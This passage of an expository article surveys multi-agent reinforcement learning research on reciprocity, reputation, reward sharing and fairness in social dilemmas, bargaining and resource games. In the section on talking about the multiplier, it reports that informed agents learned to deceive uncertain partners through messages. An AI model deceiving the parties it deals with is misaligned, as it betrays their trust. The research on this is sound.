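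The strength of this effect can be calculated by scaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection is worth 0. The temptation payoff is then a, and the sucker payoff is b. With n rounds left, a selfish player that defects gets at most a now and nothing later. If it cooperates, it gets at least b now, and Kreps and colleagues show that the remaining rounds are worth at least δ(n − 2) + 3b − a. Cooperating is therefore better whenever n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ.

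The prisoner's dilemma from the opening section has a = 2 and b = −1 on this scale. If δ is 0.1, the formula gives 82 rounds, so in a 1,000-round game a selfish player would imitate tit-for-tat for at least the first 918. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the game, so defection takes up a smaller share of longer games. The bound is loose, and in a ten-round game with these payoffs it guarantees nothing, however large δ is.

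The doubt can be indirect. Suppose the first player knows that the second is selfish, but the second isn't sure that the first knows. The second will still imitate tit-for-tat, and the first will pretend to be fooled, because both gain from it.

In the second model, the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last few rounds. This requires both players to be unsure, because if everyone knows that one of them is selfish, the only equilibrium is constant defection. Even when both are unsure, there are other equilibria without lasting cooperation, and players cooperate only if each expects the other to.

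Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory with human players and reported that the reputation model seemed to predict their behaviour well. But a learning algorithm may never find a particular equilibrium. In games with no fixed end, cooperation can be an equilibrium even between players known to be selfish, but agents trained by reinforcement learning still tend to end up defecting.

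### Mixing the agents' rewards

Baker thought that agents might learn to reciprocate if their partners varied enough. An agent that trained against constant defectors half the time and tit-for-tat players the other half would learn to cooperate only with partners that cooperate. But when two selfish agents train together, both soon settle on defection, so neither meets a partner that rewards cooperation.

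Baker's method, *randomised uncertain social preferences*, creates this variety by changing what the agents want. Each training episode starts with three steps:

1. The program divides the agents into groups at random. A group can consist of a single agent.
2. For each agent, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every member of its group, including itself. It then scales these numbers so that they add up to 1. They are the weights that the agent's reward gives to each member's payoff.
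3. Each agent receives a noisy reading of all the weights. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent and each weight, up to a maximum called σ_max, and tells the agent how noisy each reading is.

The weights form a matrix T with one row for each agent. If agents 1 and 2 are in a group and agent 3 is alone, T might look like this:

| | Payoff of agent 1 | Payoff of agent 2 | Payoff of agent 3 |
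|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward of agent 1** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Reward of agent 2** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Reward of agent 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The noise also covers an agent's own row.

After training, Baker tested the agents in the original game. Each agent was then rewarded only for its own payoff, and its readings were exact. Reward sharing during the test therefore can't explain any cooperation in it.

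### When sharing makes cooperation worthwhile

In Baker's dilemma, with R = 2, P = 0, S = −2 and T = 4 (the temptation payoff, not the matrix), cooperating costs an agent 2 and gives its partner 4, whatever the partner does. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own payoff and 1 − w on its partner's. Its rewards are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 4 − 6w |
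| **Agent defects** | 6w − 2 | 0 |

In both columns, cooperating earns 4 − 6w more than defecting, so it is the better choice exactly when w is below 2/3. In a single round of the example matrix, agent 1 (w = 0.6) does better by cooperating and agent 2 (w = 0.75) by defecting.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls this kind of threshold the *self-interest level*, the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while exchanging enough to resolve the dilemma. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the level is 3/4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to more complex games, where the level can't be read from a payoff table. Its method trains selfish agents first, then raises the share of rewards they exchange until their policies become cooperative.

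Those agents exchange a fixed share by agreement. In Baker's training, an agent has to infer its partner's weights from the partner's behaviour, and can also learn something about its own weights that way. Suppose one agent can read T exactly and another gets readings too noisy to use. The program puts them in the same group half the time. For the uninformed agent, w is 1 if it is alone and averages 1/2 if it is in the group, so the overall average is 3/4. Its expected gain from cooperating is 4 − 6 × 3/4 = −0.5, so it should defect.

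Now suppose the uninformed agent sees the informed agent cooperate. In a single round, the informed agent cooperates only if its w is below 2/3, which happens three quarters of the time when the two are grouped and never when they are not. The uninformed agent can conclude that they are grouped, and its expected gain from cooperating rises to 4 − 6 × 1/2 = 1. If the informed agent defects, the chance that they are grouped falls to one in five, and the expected gain falls to −1.4. The uninformed agent therefore does best by copying its partner's last move, as in tit-for-tat.

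This calculation ignores later rounds and assumes that the program draws the two agents' weights independently. A trained network doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but the calculation shows how private information about shared interests could lead an agent to learn to reciprocate.

### What the agents learned in the repeated dilemma

Training episodes had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, while tests lasted exactly ten rounds. Selfish agents Baker trained for comparison always ended up defecting. Agents trained with random preferences learned to cooperate with one another, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they hadn't just learned to cooperate with everyone.

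Baker then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- **Identical readings.** When both agents received the same noisy readings, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting.
- **Equal noise levels.** When the agents had the same noise levels but separate readings, they cooperated with each other. However, they often went on cooperating with a partner that always defected.
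- **Equal sharing, fully visible.** When group members shared rewards about equally and all readings were exact, reciprocity never emerged.
- **No past partners.** By default, each agent had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy. Without this, reciprocity was much less stable.

The first and third results fit the two-agent example. If both agents have the same readings, a partner's move reveals nothing new about the weights. If sharing is equal and visible, every agent knows whether w is 1/2 or 1, so it can always cooperate when w is 1/2 and always defect when w is 1, without paying attention to its partner.

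The equal-sharing experiments used a lenient test for reciprocity. Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least once more against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. An agent that defected twice against the defector and once against the cooperator would pass, though few people would call it reciprocal.

It is also unclear why the agents still reciprocate in the final test. By then they know that they share no reward, so they can't learn anything about their own reward from a partner's cooperation. Reciprocating can still increase an agent's own reward in a repeated game, and the agents may have learned this. They may also be carrying over a habit from training. Baker mentions that agents generally did better in the test if he told them their readings were uncertain, even though the readings were accurate, which suggests that habit plays some part.

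### Keeping track of reputations

Baker also tested whether agents would judge a partner by its treatment of others. In each round, two of three agents, picked at random, played the dilemma while the third watched. In one test, the trained agent only watched until the last round, then faced a partner that had always cooperated or always defected. It usually did the same to that partner. Selfish agents never learned this, and neither did agents trained with random preferences but exact readings of them.

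A harder test required an agent to remember its own good experience with a partner. The agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent. That second agent then played a constant defector, and after that the first agent played both of them. Ideally, it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. In the best runs, it cooperated up to 60 per cent more with its old partner than with the defector, but results varied a lot between runs. The agents learned this only when they had noisy readings and often met earlier versions of the policy during training. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more stably if the weights could also be negative, so that an agent could gain from another's loss, but he reports this only as an informal observation.

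### Forming pairs and leaving someone out

In *Prisoner's Buddy*, each agent chooses another agent or sits out the round. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If an agent's choice isn't returned, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair, and Alice switches to Eve, who also chooses Alice. If Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 3 for that round and Bob loses 2.

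With five players, selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs, which often lasted for most of the episode. The pairs were more stable when readings were noisier and when training split the agents into separate groups instead of linking every agent to every other.

Five agents can form only two pairs, so one is always left over. If the same pairs last for all ten paid rounds of a typical episode, four agents collect 20 each and the fifth collects nothing. If the agents took turns sitting out, each would collect 16. The total is the same, but the Gini coefficient is 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

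The inequality is more severe in *Oasis*, a simulated physical world with three agents and one source of food. Each agent starts with 20 health and loses 1 per time step. The food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, enough for two agents but not for three. Agents can also attack each other. They receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive and lose 100 when they die, then wait 100 steps at the edge of the map before returning.

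Selfish agents died often, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents with random preferences died less often and earned more on average. When σ_max was 1, one agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to keep the food for themselves and drive it off.

Alice and Bob are cooperating, since each gives up short-term chances to betray the other. Baker points out that when the excluded agent, Eve, returns at full health, Alice could abandon an injured Bob and team up with Eve. But Alice's loyalty to Bob also keeps Eve away from the food. For the deaths to be shared more equally, the agents would have to change partners from time to time.

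Baker's measure of team formation reflects the same conflict, because it rates a team as more successful when deaths are spread less equally among the agents. He uses entropy, which is highest when deaths are spread evenly, and treats a fall in entropy as a sign that a team has formed. For three agents with equal shares of the deaths, the entropy is about 1.10. If one agent suffers 90 per cent of the deaths and the others 5 per cent each, it is about 0.39.

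The outcome may still be fair ex ante, because the agents start in random places and each probably has about the same chance of being excluded. Ex post, one agent dies repeatedly as a result of the others' cooperation.

### Costs and limits of the method

Baker describes teams as slow to form in Oasis, where 1,000 training iterations used about 3.8 million episodes. The training ran for about half a day on eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors. Better policies than the ones the agents learned were possible, since agents trained in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more consistently and earned more. Baker concluded that the method was not a complete solution and needed testing with larger groups.

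Hidden information also wasn't always necessary. In Harvest and Cleanup, the two apple-picking games described earlier, rewarding agents for one another's success through random preferences was enough to produce high collective rewards, whether or not the readings were noisy.

In the repeated dilemma, the agents could see every move. According to *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), reciprocity becomes harder when agents can't observe each other's cooperative acts, because they can't easily tell whether the cooperation will last. One remedy the paper suggests is to make agents better at predicting what others will do.

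### Hiding the partner's strategy

Baker hid the agents' rewards, as in the second model of Kreps and colleagues. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, hid the partner's strategy, which is closer to the first model. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs half the size of Baker's. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program, without being told which kind of partner it had. The program cooperated with fixed probabilities, chosen at random, that depended on the outcome of the previous round.

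The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. They ended up defecting when the researchers either told each agent who its partner was or removed the simple programs from training.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that faces many kinds of partner learns to work out what each one is doing and adapt during the game. This makes it exploitable, because a partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

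They tested these steps separately. They trained an agent against the simple programs until it could adapt to each one, stopped its learning, and then trained new agents against it. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with one algorithm and about 1.25 with the other, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. In both cases, it took a larger share than its partner. Finally, they let two such extortionists learn against each other. Both became cooperative with the first algorithm. With the second, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into defection.

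These experiments support the explanation, though the last step was unreliable with one of the algorithms. They also suggest that the cooperation has little to do with concern for fairness. Two agents end up sharing equally because each tries to exploit the other and neither succeeds. Against a partner that adapts but has stopped learning, the same process leads to an unequal split.

Weis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to large language models, which also adapt to what they read during an interaction. They tested it only on small networks in a two-player game.

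### A public good of uncertain value

Agents can also be unsure whether their interests conflict at all. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, studied this with a public goods game. Two agents have four coins each, and each agent either contributes all of them or keeps them. The program multiplies the contributions by a number f and splits the result equally. The payoffs depend on f as follows:

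| Multiplier f | Both contribute | One contributes (contributor, other) | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 each | 1, 5 | 4 each |
| 1.0 | 4 each | 2, 6 | 4 each |
| 1.5 | 6 each | 3, 7 | 4 each |
| 3.5 | 14 each | 7, 11 | 4 each |

When the multiplier on contributions is below 1, contributing destroys coins, so both agents do best if neither contributes. Between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma. Above 2, a selfish agent gains by contributing whatever its partner does.

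A pool of ten agents trained on multipliers from 0.5 to 3.5. In each epoch, two of them played 200 rounds with the same multiplier. In the uncertain version, each agent saw the multiplier with random noise added. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, which is larger than the difference between the multipliers of a typical dilemma and a fully cooperative game.

The table below gives the share of decisions in which agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is a calculated benchmark for a selfish agent that makes the best use of a single noisy reading.

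| Multiplier f | Exact reading | Noisy reading | Noisy, with reputation | Noisy, with intrinsic reward | Benchmark for noisy reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Orzan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty substantially reduces cooperation. At a multiplier of 3.5, where contributing is best for everyone, the cooperation rate fell from 0.98 to 0.40.

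The benchmark suggests that noise explains only part of this fall. Contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 2f − 4, so a selfish agent should contribute when its best estimate of f is above 2. Training multipliers were spread evenly around 2, so it should contribute whenever its reading is above 2. At a true multiplier of 3.5, the reading is above 2 in 77 per cent of cases. The trained agents contributed about half as often, so they were far more cautious than the noise justified. They had very small networks and no memory of earlier readings, but it isn't clear why this should make them cautious.

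The fall from 0.78 to 0.16 at a multiplier of 1.5 is also hard to interpret. A selfish agent with an exact reading should never contribute at that multiplier, and agents trained with a simpler algorithm did learn to keep their coins. Orzan and colleagues suggest the 0.78 may have come from the learning algorithm, which doesn't always find an equilibrium, or from training on a range with more cooperative games than competitive ones. Some of the contributions lost when noise was added may therefore have come from a learning error that happened to help the group.

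#### Reputation, steering agents and intrinsic rewards

The researchers then tried three ways to restore cooperation. The first gave each agent a good or bad reputation that its partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with a partner whose reputation was good or defecting against one whose reputation was bad. When the true multiplier was below 1, reputations stayed the same, so the system didn't punish agents for refusing to waste coins. Reputation raised contributions from 0.40 to 0.65 at a multiplier of 3.5, and from 0.16 to 0.33 at 1.5.

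The second added *steering agents*, which don't learn. They contribute whenever their reading is at least 1 and their partner has a good reputation. When steering agents made up half the pool, the contribution rate reached 0.83 at a multiplier of 3.5 and 0.64 at 1.5. It also rose to 0.34 at 0.5, where each contribution costs the pair two coins, because noisy readings were often at least 1 even though the true multiplier was lower.

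The third added an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent generates for itself instead of receiving it from the game. This was the payoff the agent would get from playing against a copy of itself at the multiplier it had observed. Two copies that contribute get 4f each, and two that keep their coins get 4, so contributing looks better whenever the observed multiplier is above 1. The intrinsic reward made up 90 per cent of the agent's total reward. Contributions rose at every multiplier, but this is weaker evidence about selfish agents because the researchers had largely built the preference for cooperation into the reward.

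Combining all three worked better in some respects. When steering agents made up half the pool, adding the intrinsic reward cut the contribution rate at a multiplier of 0.5 from 0.34 to 0.15, while the rate at a multiplier of 3.5 stayed high, at 0.91.

#### Talking about the multiplier

Agents might also overcome uncertainty by telling each other what they have observed. In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (2023), Orzan, Acar and colleagues let agents send messages before choosing an action. The messages had no fixed meaning, were free to send and did not bind the sender. When all agents were equally uncertain, communication increased cooperation. When only some were uncertain, the informed agents learned to deceive the uncertain ones. A later journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), reports the same pattern.

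The payoffs gave the informed agents a motive to deceive. At any multiplier f, an agent gains 2f when its partner contributes, so it benefits if the partner believes the multiplier is high. At f = 0.5, an agent that keeps its coins gets 5 if its partner contributes and 4 otherwise. A partner that understood this motive would ignore the messages, but the uncertain agents seem not to have learned to.

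Equally uncertain agents have the same motive to exaggerate, so the payoffs alone don't explain why communication helped them. Part of the reason may be the training objective, which included an added term that encouraged agents to send different messages for different observations. This would make the messages more informative than those selfish agents might otherwise send.

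## Fairness among trained agents in unequal positions

In Oasis, Baker's simulated world with too little food, two of three equally able agents shut out the third, and which one they excluded was largely a matter of chance. In other simulations, the positions differ by design, so that one agent earns more per apple than another or has a skill that most of its group lacks. Even agents that start out alike often take on different roles when they learn to work together. Much of this research dates from 2018 to 2023 and used small networks in simple games, so it is more useful for showing how unfairness arises than for predicting how current systems behave.

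### One pursuer makes the captures

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader that steered away from them by a fixed rule. During training, the researchers lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's. A pursuer no faster than the evader can't catch it by running straight at it, so at low speeds the pursuers had to work together.

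When the researchers rewarded each pursuer only for its own captures, the team never learned to coordinate, and its success rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no longer faster than the evader. When every pursuer received the team's total reward, the team kept succeeding even when the pursuers moved at half the evader's speed. Without being assigned roles, two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures.

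Whether this is unfair depends on what we count. All three pursuers received the same reward in training, so the Gini coefficient of their rewards was 0. Grupen and colleagues look instead at who made the captures, which matters if a capture stands for something an agent would keep, such as pay or credit. They call a team fair if knowing an agent's identity doesn't help predict its share of the captures. This means I(R; Z) = 0, where R is the distribution of captures, Z is the agent's identity, and I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If pursuer 1 always makes the capture, we can predict who made it from identity alone, so I is high. A team that never catches anything also scores 0, and the measure improved at low speeds partly because the pursuers were all failing.

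### Giving every agent the same policy

As a remedy, Grupen and colleagues proposed that all the pursuers use the same network. This makes the team's joint policy *equivariant*, meaning that swapping two agents' positions also swaps their actions.

Suppose there are two pursuers, and pursuer 1 starts in the north and makes the capture. If the two trade places, pursuer 2 does what pursuer 1 did, because they share a policy. They are also equally fast, so the evader and the rest of the environment respond in the same way, and pursuer 2 makes the capture.

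| Start | Captures by pursuer 1 | Captures by pursuer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuer 1 in the north | 1 | 0 |
| Pursuer 2 in the north | 0 | 1 |
| Average, if both starts are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pursuers have the same expected number of captures, but in each episode one of them makes all the captures, so the outcome is fair ex ante but not ex post. The proof also assumes that the agents are identical in everything that affects their performance and that their starting positions are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the agents' positions gives an equally likely arrangement. If pursuer 1 always started in the north, it would make every capture despite having the same policy as pursuer 2.

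A scheduling task in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) shows how unequal a single episode can be. Four agents on a small grid compete for one square, which gives a reward of 1 per time step to whichever agent is standing on it. The square moves to a random place between episodes, and all four agents share one network. Selfish agents kept the square occupied 96 per cent of the time, but the most successful agent held it for 88 per cent on average, and the least successful never got it.

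Sharing a policy resembles a veil of ignorance in that nobody can tailor the policy to a particular agent. However, no agent chooses a rule without knowing its position, as people behind a veil do. The design removes only the agent's identity from the policy, so each agent still sees where it is and acts accordingly. The design also doesn't limit how unequal the positions can be. A policy that gives everything to whichever pursuer starts in the north satisfies the theorem, but someone applying maximin behind a veil would prefer almost any rule that left the southern pursuer with something.

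In the experiments, the shared policy spread captures among the pursuers much more evenly than separate policies did, but its success rate fell much faster once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9 times the evader's. Grupen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fixed roles. The theorem would allow roles that depend on position, with the nearest pursuer making the capture, but training evidently didn't produce a version of these that worked at low speeds.

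They also tried a softer method, in which each pursuer kept its own network but was penalized for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. With a moderate penalty, captures were spread more equally among the pursuers with little drop in the total, as long as the pursuers had at least 0.8 times the evader's speed. For slower teams, greater equality meant fewer captures.

### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

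Equivariance only guarantees fairness between agents that are alike. A more direct approach is to penalise inequality in the reward itself. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* adapted a model from behavioural economics for this purpose. Each agent i learns to maximise

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents. Here rᵢ is the reward the agent has just received, and eᵢ is a running total of its rewards in which older ones count for less. The program needs this running total because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment. The first sum penalises an agent for being behind others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the second penalises it for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

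Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if three agents had running totals of 12, 10 and 2, the poorest would lose 45 points and the richest only 0.3. The method assumes that payoffs are public, because each agent must know every other agent's running total at every step to compute its penalty. The researchers let the agents observe these totals.

Guilt worked better in Cleanup, where agents have to do unpaid work for the group, while envy worked better in Harvest, where they have to avoid taking too much. Envious agents in Harvest fined those who over-harvested, and one envious agent among five was enough to help, whereas more agents had to feel guilt for it to work. Both penalties arrive soon after the selfish act, long before the damage to the orchard shows, so a learning algorithm can more easily connect the penalty to the act.

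Jiang and Lu tried the same penalties in their scheduling task. The gap between agents narrowed, with shares of the time ranging from 4 to 35 per cent, but the square was now in use only 72 per cent of the time. Their own method rewards each agent for being close to the group's average and for the average being high:

fair-efficient reward = (ū/c) ÷ (0.1 + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the average for the group, and c is the most an agent can get in one step. If the square is always in use, ū is 0.25. An agent at the average then gets 2.5, and one 50 per cent above or below it gets about 0.42. The method also trains several policies for each agent, one of them purely selfish, and a controller that switches between them. With this method, the square was in use 90 per cent of the time, and the agents' shares ranged from 18 to 28 per cent.

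Training agents to be fair even raised the total catch slightly in a game where ten agents chased targets and grew bigger and faster with each one they caught. Selfish agents caught 791 targets, with individual totals from 1 to 202. Agents trained with Jiang and Lu's method caught 830, with individual totals from 79 to 94.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Penalties for inequality treat a difference in reward as a sign that somebody has behaved badly. This makes sense if the agents face the same incentives. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied social dilemmas in which they don't. In one of their examples, two prisoners play a prisoner's dilemma, but agent 2 has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers:

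| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gains one year by defecting. If agent 2 also has the envy penalty, applied directly to this single round, defecting reduces that penalty by 3α because it narrows the gap between the agents from five years to two. With α = 5, a penalty meant to encourage cooperation raises agent 2's gain from defecting from 1 to 16.

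Demir and colleagues fix this by measuring each agent's reward on its own scale, from its lowest reward to its highest. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both agents, so there is no gap to cause envy. If agent 2 defects against a cooperator, it scores 1 and agent 1 scores 0, so agent 2 now incurs a guilt penalty.

They also multiplied each agent's penalties by a weight they chose, so that agents with more influence over the environment can have a stronger social motive. Finally, they removed the need for agents to see everyone's rewards. Each agent keeps an estimate of how the others are doing. It updates the estimate for agents it can see, and for the others, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent in view. This still relies on agents sharing accurate information about their rewards, so it would need changes if they had a reason to lie.

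The researchers tested the combined method in two games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent can pick up coins of either colour, but each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. One agent got 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to about zero. The original inequity-aversion penalties helped somewhat, while with the revised version both agents learned to take only their own coins.

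In Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. Under the original penalties, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Another fairness method rewards agents for keeping a target ratio between their own reward and the others' average. It led the low earners to shoot at the high earners in particular, since this narrowed the gap. Under the revised versions of both methods, the low earners collected apples too and no longer singled out the high earners.

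Rescaling also changes what counts as fair. If a high earner and a low earner pick the same number of apples, the high earner gets three times as much reward, and the method can treat this as equal. The program bases each agent's scale on the rewards it has received so far in the episode, so an agent that has received very little could appear to be doing as well as one that has received a lot.

### Rewarding help for the worst-off

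Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, used maximin instead of comparing every agent with every other. Their RAWL·E agents live in groups of four and collect berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

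After each action, the program checks the well-being of the worst-off agent, measured by how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carries. The agent that acted gets a bonus of 0.4 if this minimum has risen. In the experiments, it loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else, whereas the paper's general formula penalises an agent only if the minimum falls.

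Another part of the program records what each agent does as if-then rules, and counts a rule as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents follow it. One norm was to throw a berry if the agent was in good health, had a moderate supply and had a neighbour who was doing badly. Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with a baseline group that had no maximin bonus. In the allotments, the averages over 2,000 episodes were:

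| | Baseline | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode (at most 50 steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The gains in well-being and equality were statistically significant, but the increases in total berries eaten and in the fewest eaten by any agent were not. Both groups got 0.5 points for throwing a berry, but the researchers cut the RAWL·E agents' reward for eating or finding one from 1 to 0.8 so that their bonus wouldn't raise their total reward. This made throwing more attractive relative to eating, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

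RAWL·E agents know their own position and can see everyone's well-being, so they are not behind a veil of ignorance, and the researchers wrote Rawls's maximin principle into the reward. The experiment therefore shows how a group does when its members are rewarded for following maximin, but not whether they would choose it.

### Conventions that disadvantage a minority

RAWL·E agents can help the worst-off because they can see who is worst off. When agents can't see one another's relevant traits, they may judge by group membership instead. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpi and Cunningham, 2023) simulates this in a market for wood and stone. Choppers succeed at chopping wood 95 per cent of the time and at mining stone 15 per cent of the time, and for miners these rates are reversed. An agent can sell two units of either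 material for a coin, but only if the buyer correctly guesses which material it is selling.

The buyer sees a code for the agent's group and a code unique to the agent, but not its skill. In the Wood group, most of these agents are choppers and a minority are miners, while in the Stone group it is the other way round. (Both groups also contain a few builders, and a third group consists mostly of builders.)

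When the buyer guessed at random, agents stuck to the work they were good at, and the majority and minority earned about the same. When the buyer learned to predict, minority agents spent slightly more time on work they were bad at than on work they were good at. The majority earned more than they had with the random buyer and the minority earned less, while the average across both groups rose.

A rough calculation shows why a selfish miner in the Wood group would conform. If the buyer guesses correctly, the miner needs about two attempts to mine two units of stone and one step to sell them, so it earns a coin about every three steps. But if the buyer expects wood from everyone in the group, stone earns nothing. The miner can still earn a coin about every 14 steps by selling wood, since chopping two units takes about 13 attempts.

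The buyer could have avoided this by learning the individual codes. Miners could then have sold stone as easily as choppers sold wood, and the buyer would have made fewer mistakes. But there are many more individuals than groups, especially in a large population, so individual codes take more learning. Consistent with this, minority agents conformed more in larger populations and when they made up a smaller share of their group.

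### Choosing partners by colour

In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) found a similar shortcut when agents chose their own partners. *Statistical discrimination* means judging individuals by a visible trait because it has been associated with something harder to see, and it doesn't require dislike of the group.

In the game, six players pair up to row boats across a river. A boat moves fastest if both rowers paddle. A player can also flail, which is slow and takes points from a paddling partner. Players can see whether others are purple or teal before choosing a partner, but they can see how someone rows only during a race. Players also wear badges, so an agent could recognise a good partner in a later race.

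The researchers trained each learner with 20 bots. Half the bots were purple and half were reliable paddlers, and the researchers varied how strongly colour correlated with rowing style. They then tested the learner with new bots whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed, and scored whether it chose partners by colour or by behaviour. An agent that rowed 25 races with purple paddlers and 25 with purple flailers would score 50, while one that rowed 25 with purple paddlers and 25 with teal paddlers would score −50.

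Agents trained with strongly biased groups kept choosing by colour, even though it no longer helped them. The effect grew roughly in line with the bias in training. Having more races and a memory reduced it, but no type of agent reliably learned to ignore colour. In episodes of eight races, the average score fell from 6.8 in the first race to 4.6 in the last for agents with memory, and rose from 8.7 to 13.2 for agents without it. These averages include agents trained in groups with little or no bias.

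Paddlers of the wrong colour lost partners through no fault of their own, but choosing by colour can also lower the chooser's score. In the researchers' theoretical model, suppose mutual cooperation earns an agent 3 points, cooperating with a defector earns it 0, and half the partners of the chosen colour cooperate. Over eight races, an agent that always picks that colour and never leaves a bad partner averages 12 points. An agent that leaves partners who defect averages about 21, and one that also watches how everyone else rows averages 22.5. The trained agents behaved most like the first of these, although they could see everything they needed to behave like the third.

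### Fairness that emerged and fairness that was built in

In the experiments that made outcomes fairer, the researchers built fairness into the design, through a shared network in the pursuit game and through the reward in the others. Where roughly equal outcomes emerged without this, the agents often coordinated little. When the buyer in Tang's market guessed at random, the minority earned as much as the majority, but average earnings were lower. Grupen and colleagues' hand-written pursuers, which each ran straight at the evader, shared their captures evenly but made few at low speeds. The extortionists in the previous section are an exception, since they often reached equal and fairly high payoffs.

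Agents that learn to coordinate have no incentive to divide the gains evenly unless an uneven split lowers their own rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes fairness as often independent of cooperation and efficiency.

Recent methods mostly try to build fairness in more reliably. One problem with penalties such as envy and guilt is that they depend on what the other agents have earned so far, so the same action in the same situation can bring different rewards at different times. Xu and Lemlouma (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead change how much each agent's expected return counts when the policies are updated. A parameter, also called α but unrelated to envy, moves the objective from the group's total reward towards a fairer distribution. They report higher total rewards and better social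 outcomes than the standard algorithms achieved in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) treats a fair division of work as a constraint and automatically adjusts the penalty for violating it during training.

These methods generally need information about how well each agent is doing. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) studies agents with private types that affect their rewards. A separate party, the principal, offers every agent the same simple contract, so it doesn't have to ask the agents for their types.

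## Bargaining and resource sharing when payoffs are private

Agents haggling over a price have a reason to hide what the deal is worth to them, because the other side could use that information to get better terms. Most recent research on this uses language-model agents, partly because people have begun to let such agents negotiate for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade for about seventy people, and that the models closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

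### One trade, many prices

Suppose it costs a seller 40 to supply an item that a buyer values at 100. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − p. Their total gain, called the surplus, is 60 at any price. Every price from 40 to 100 is therefore efficient, but only 70 divides the surplus equally.

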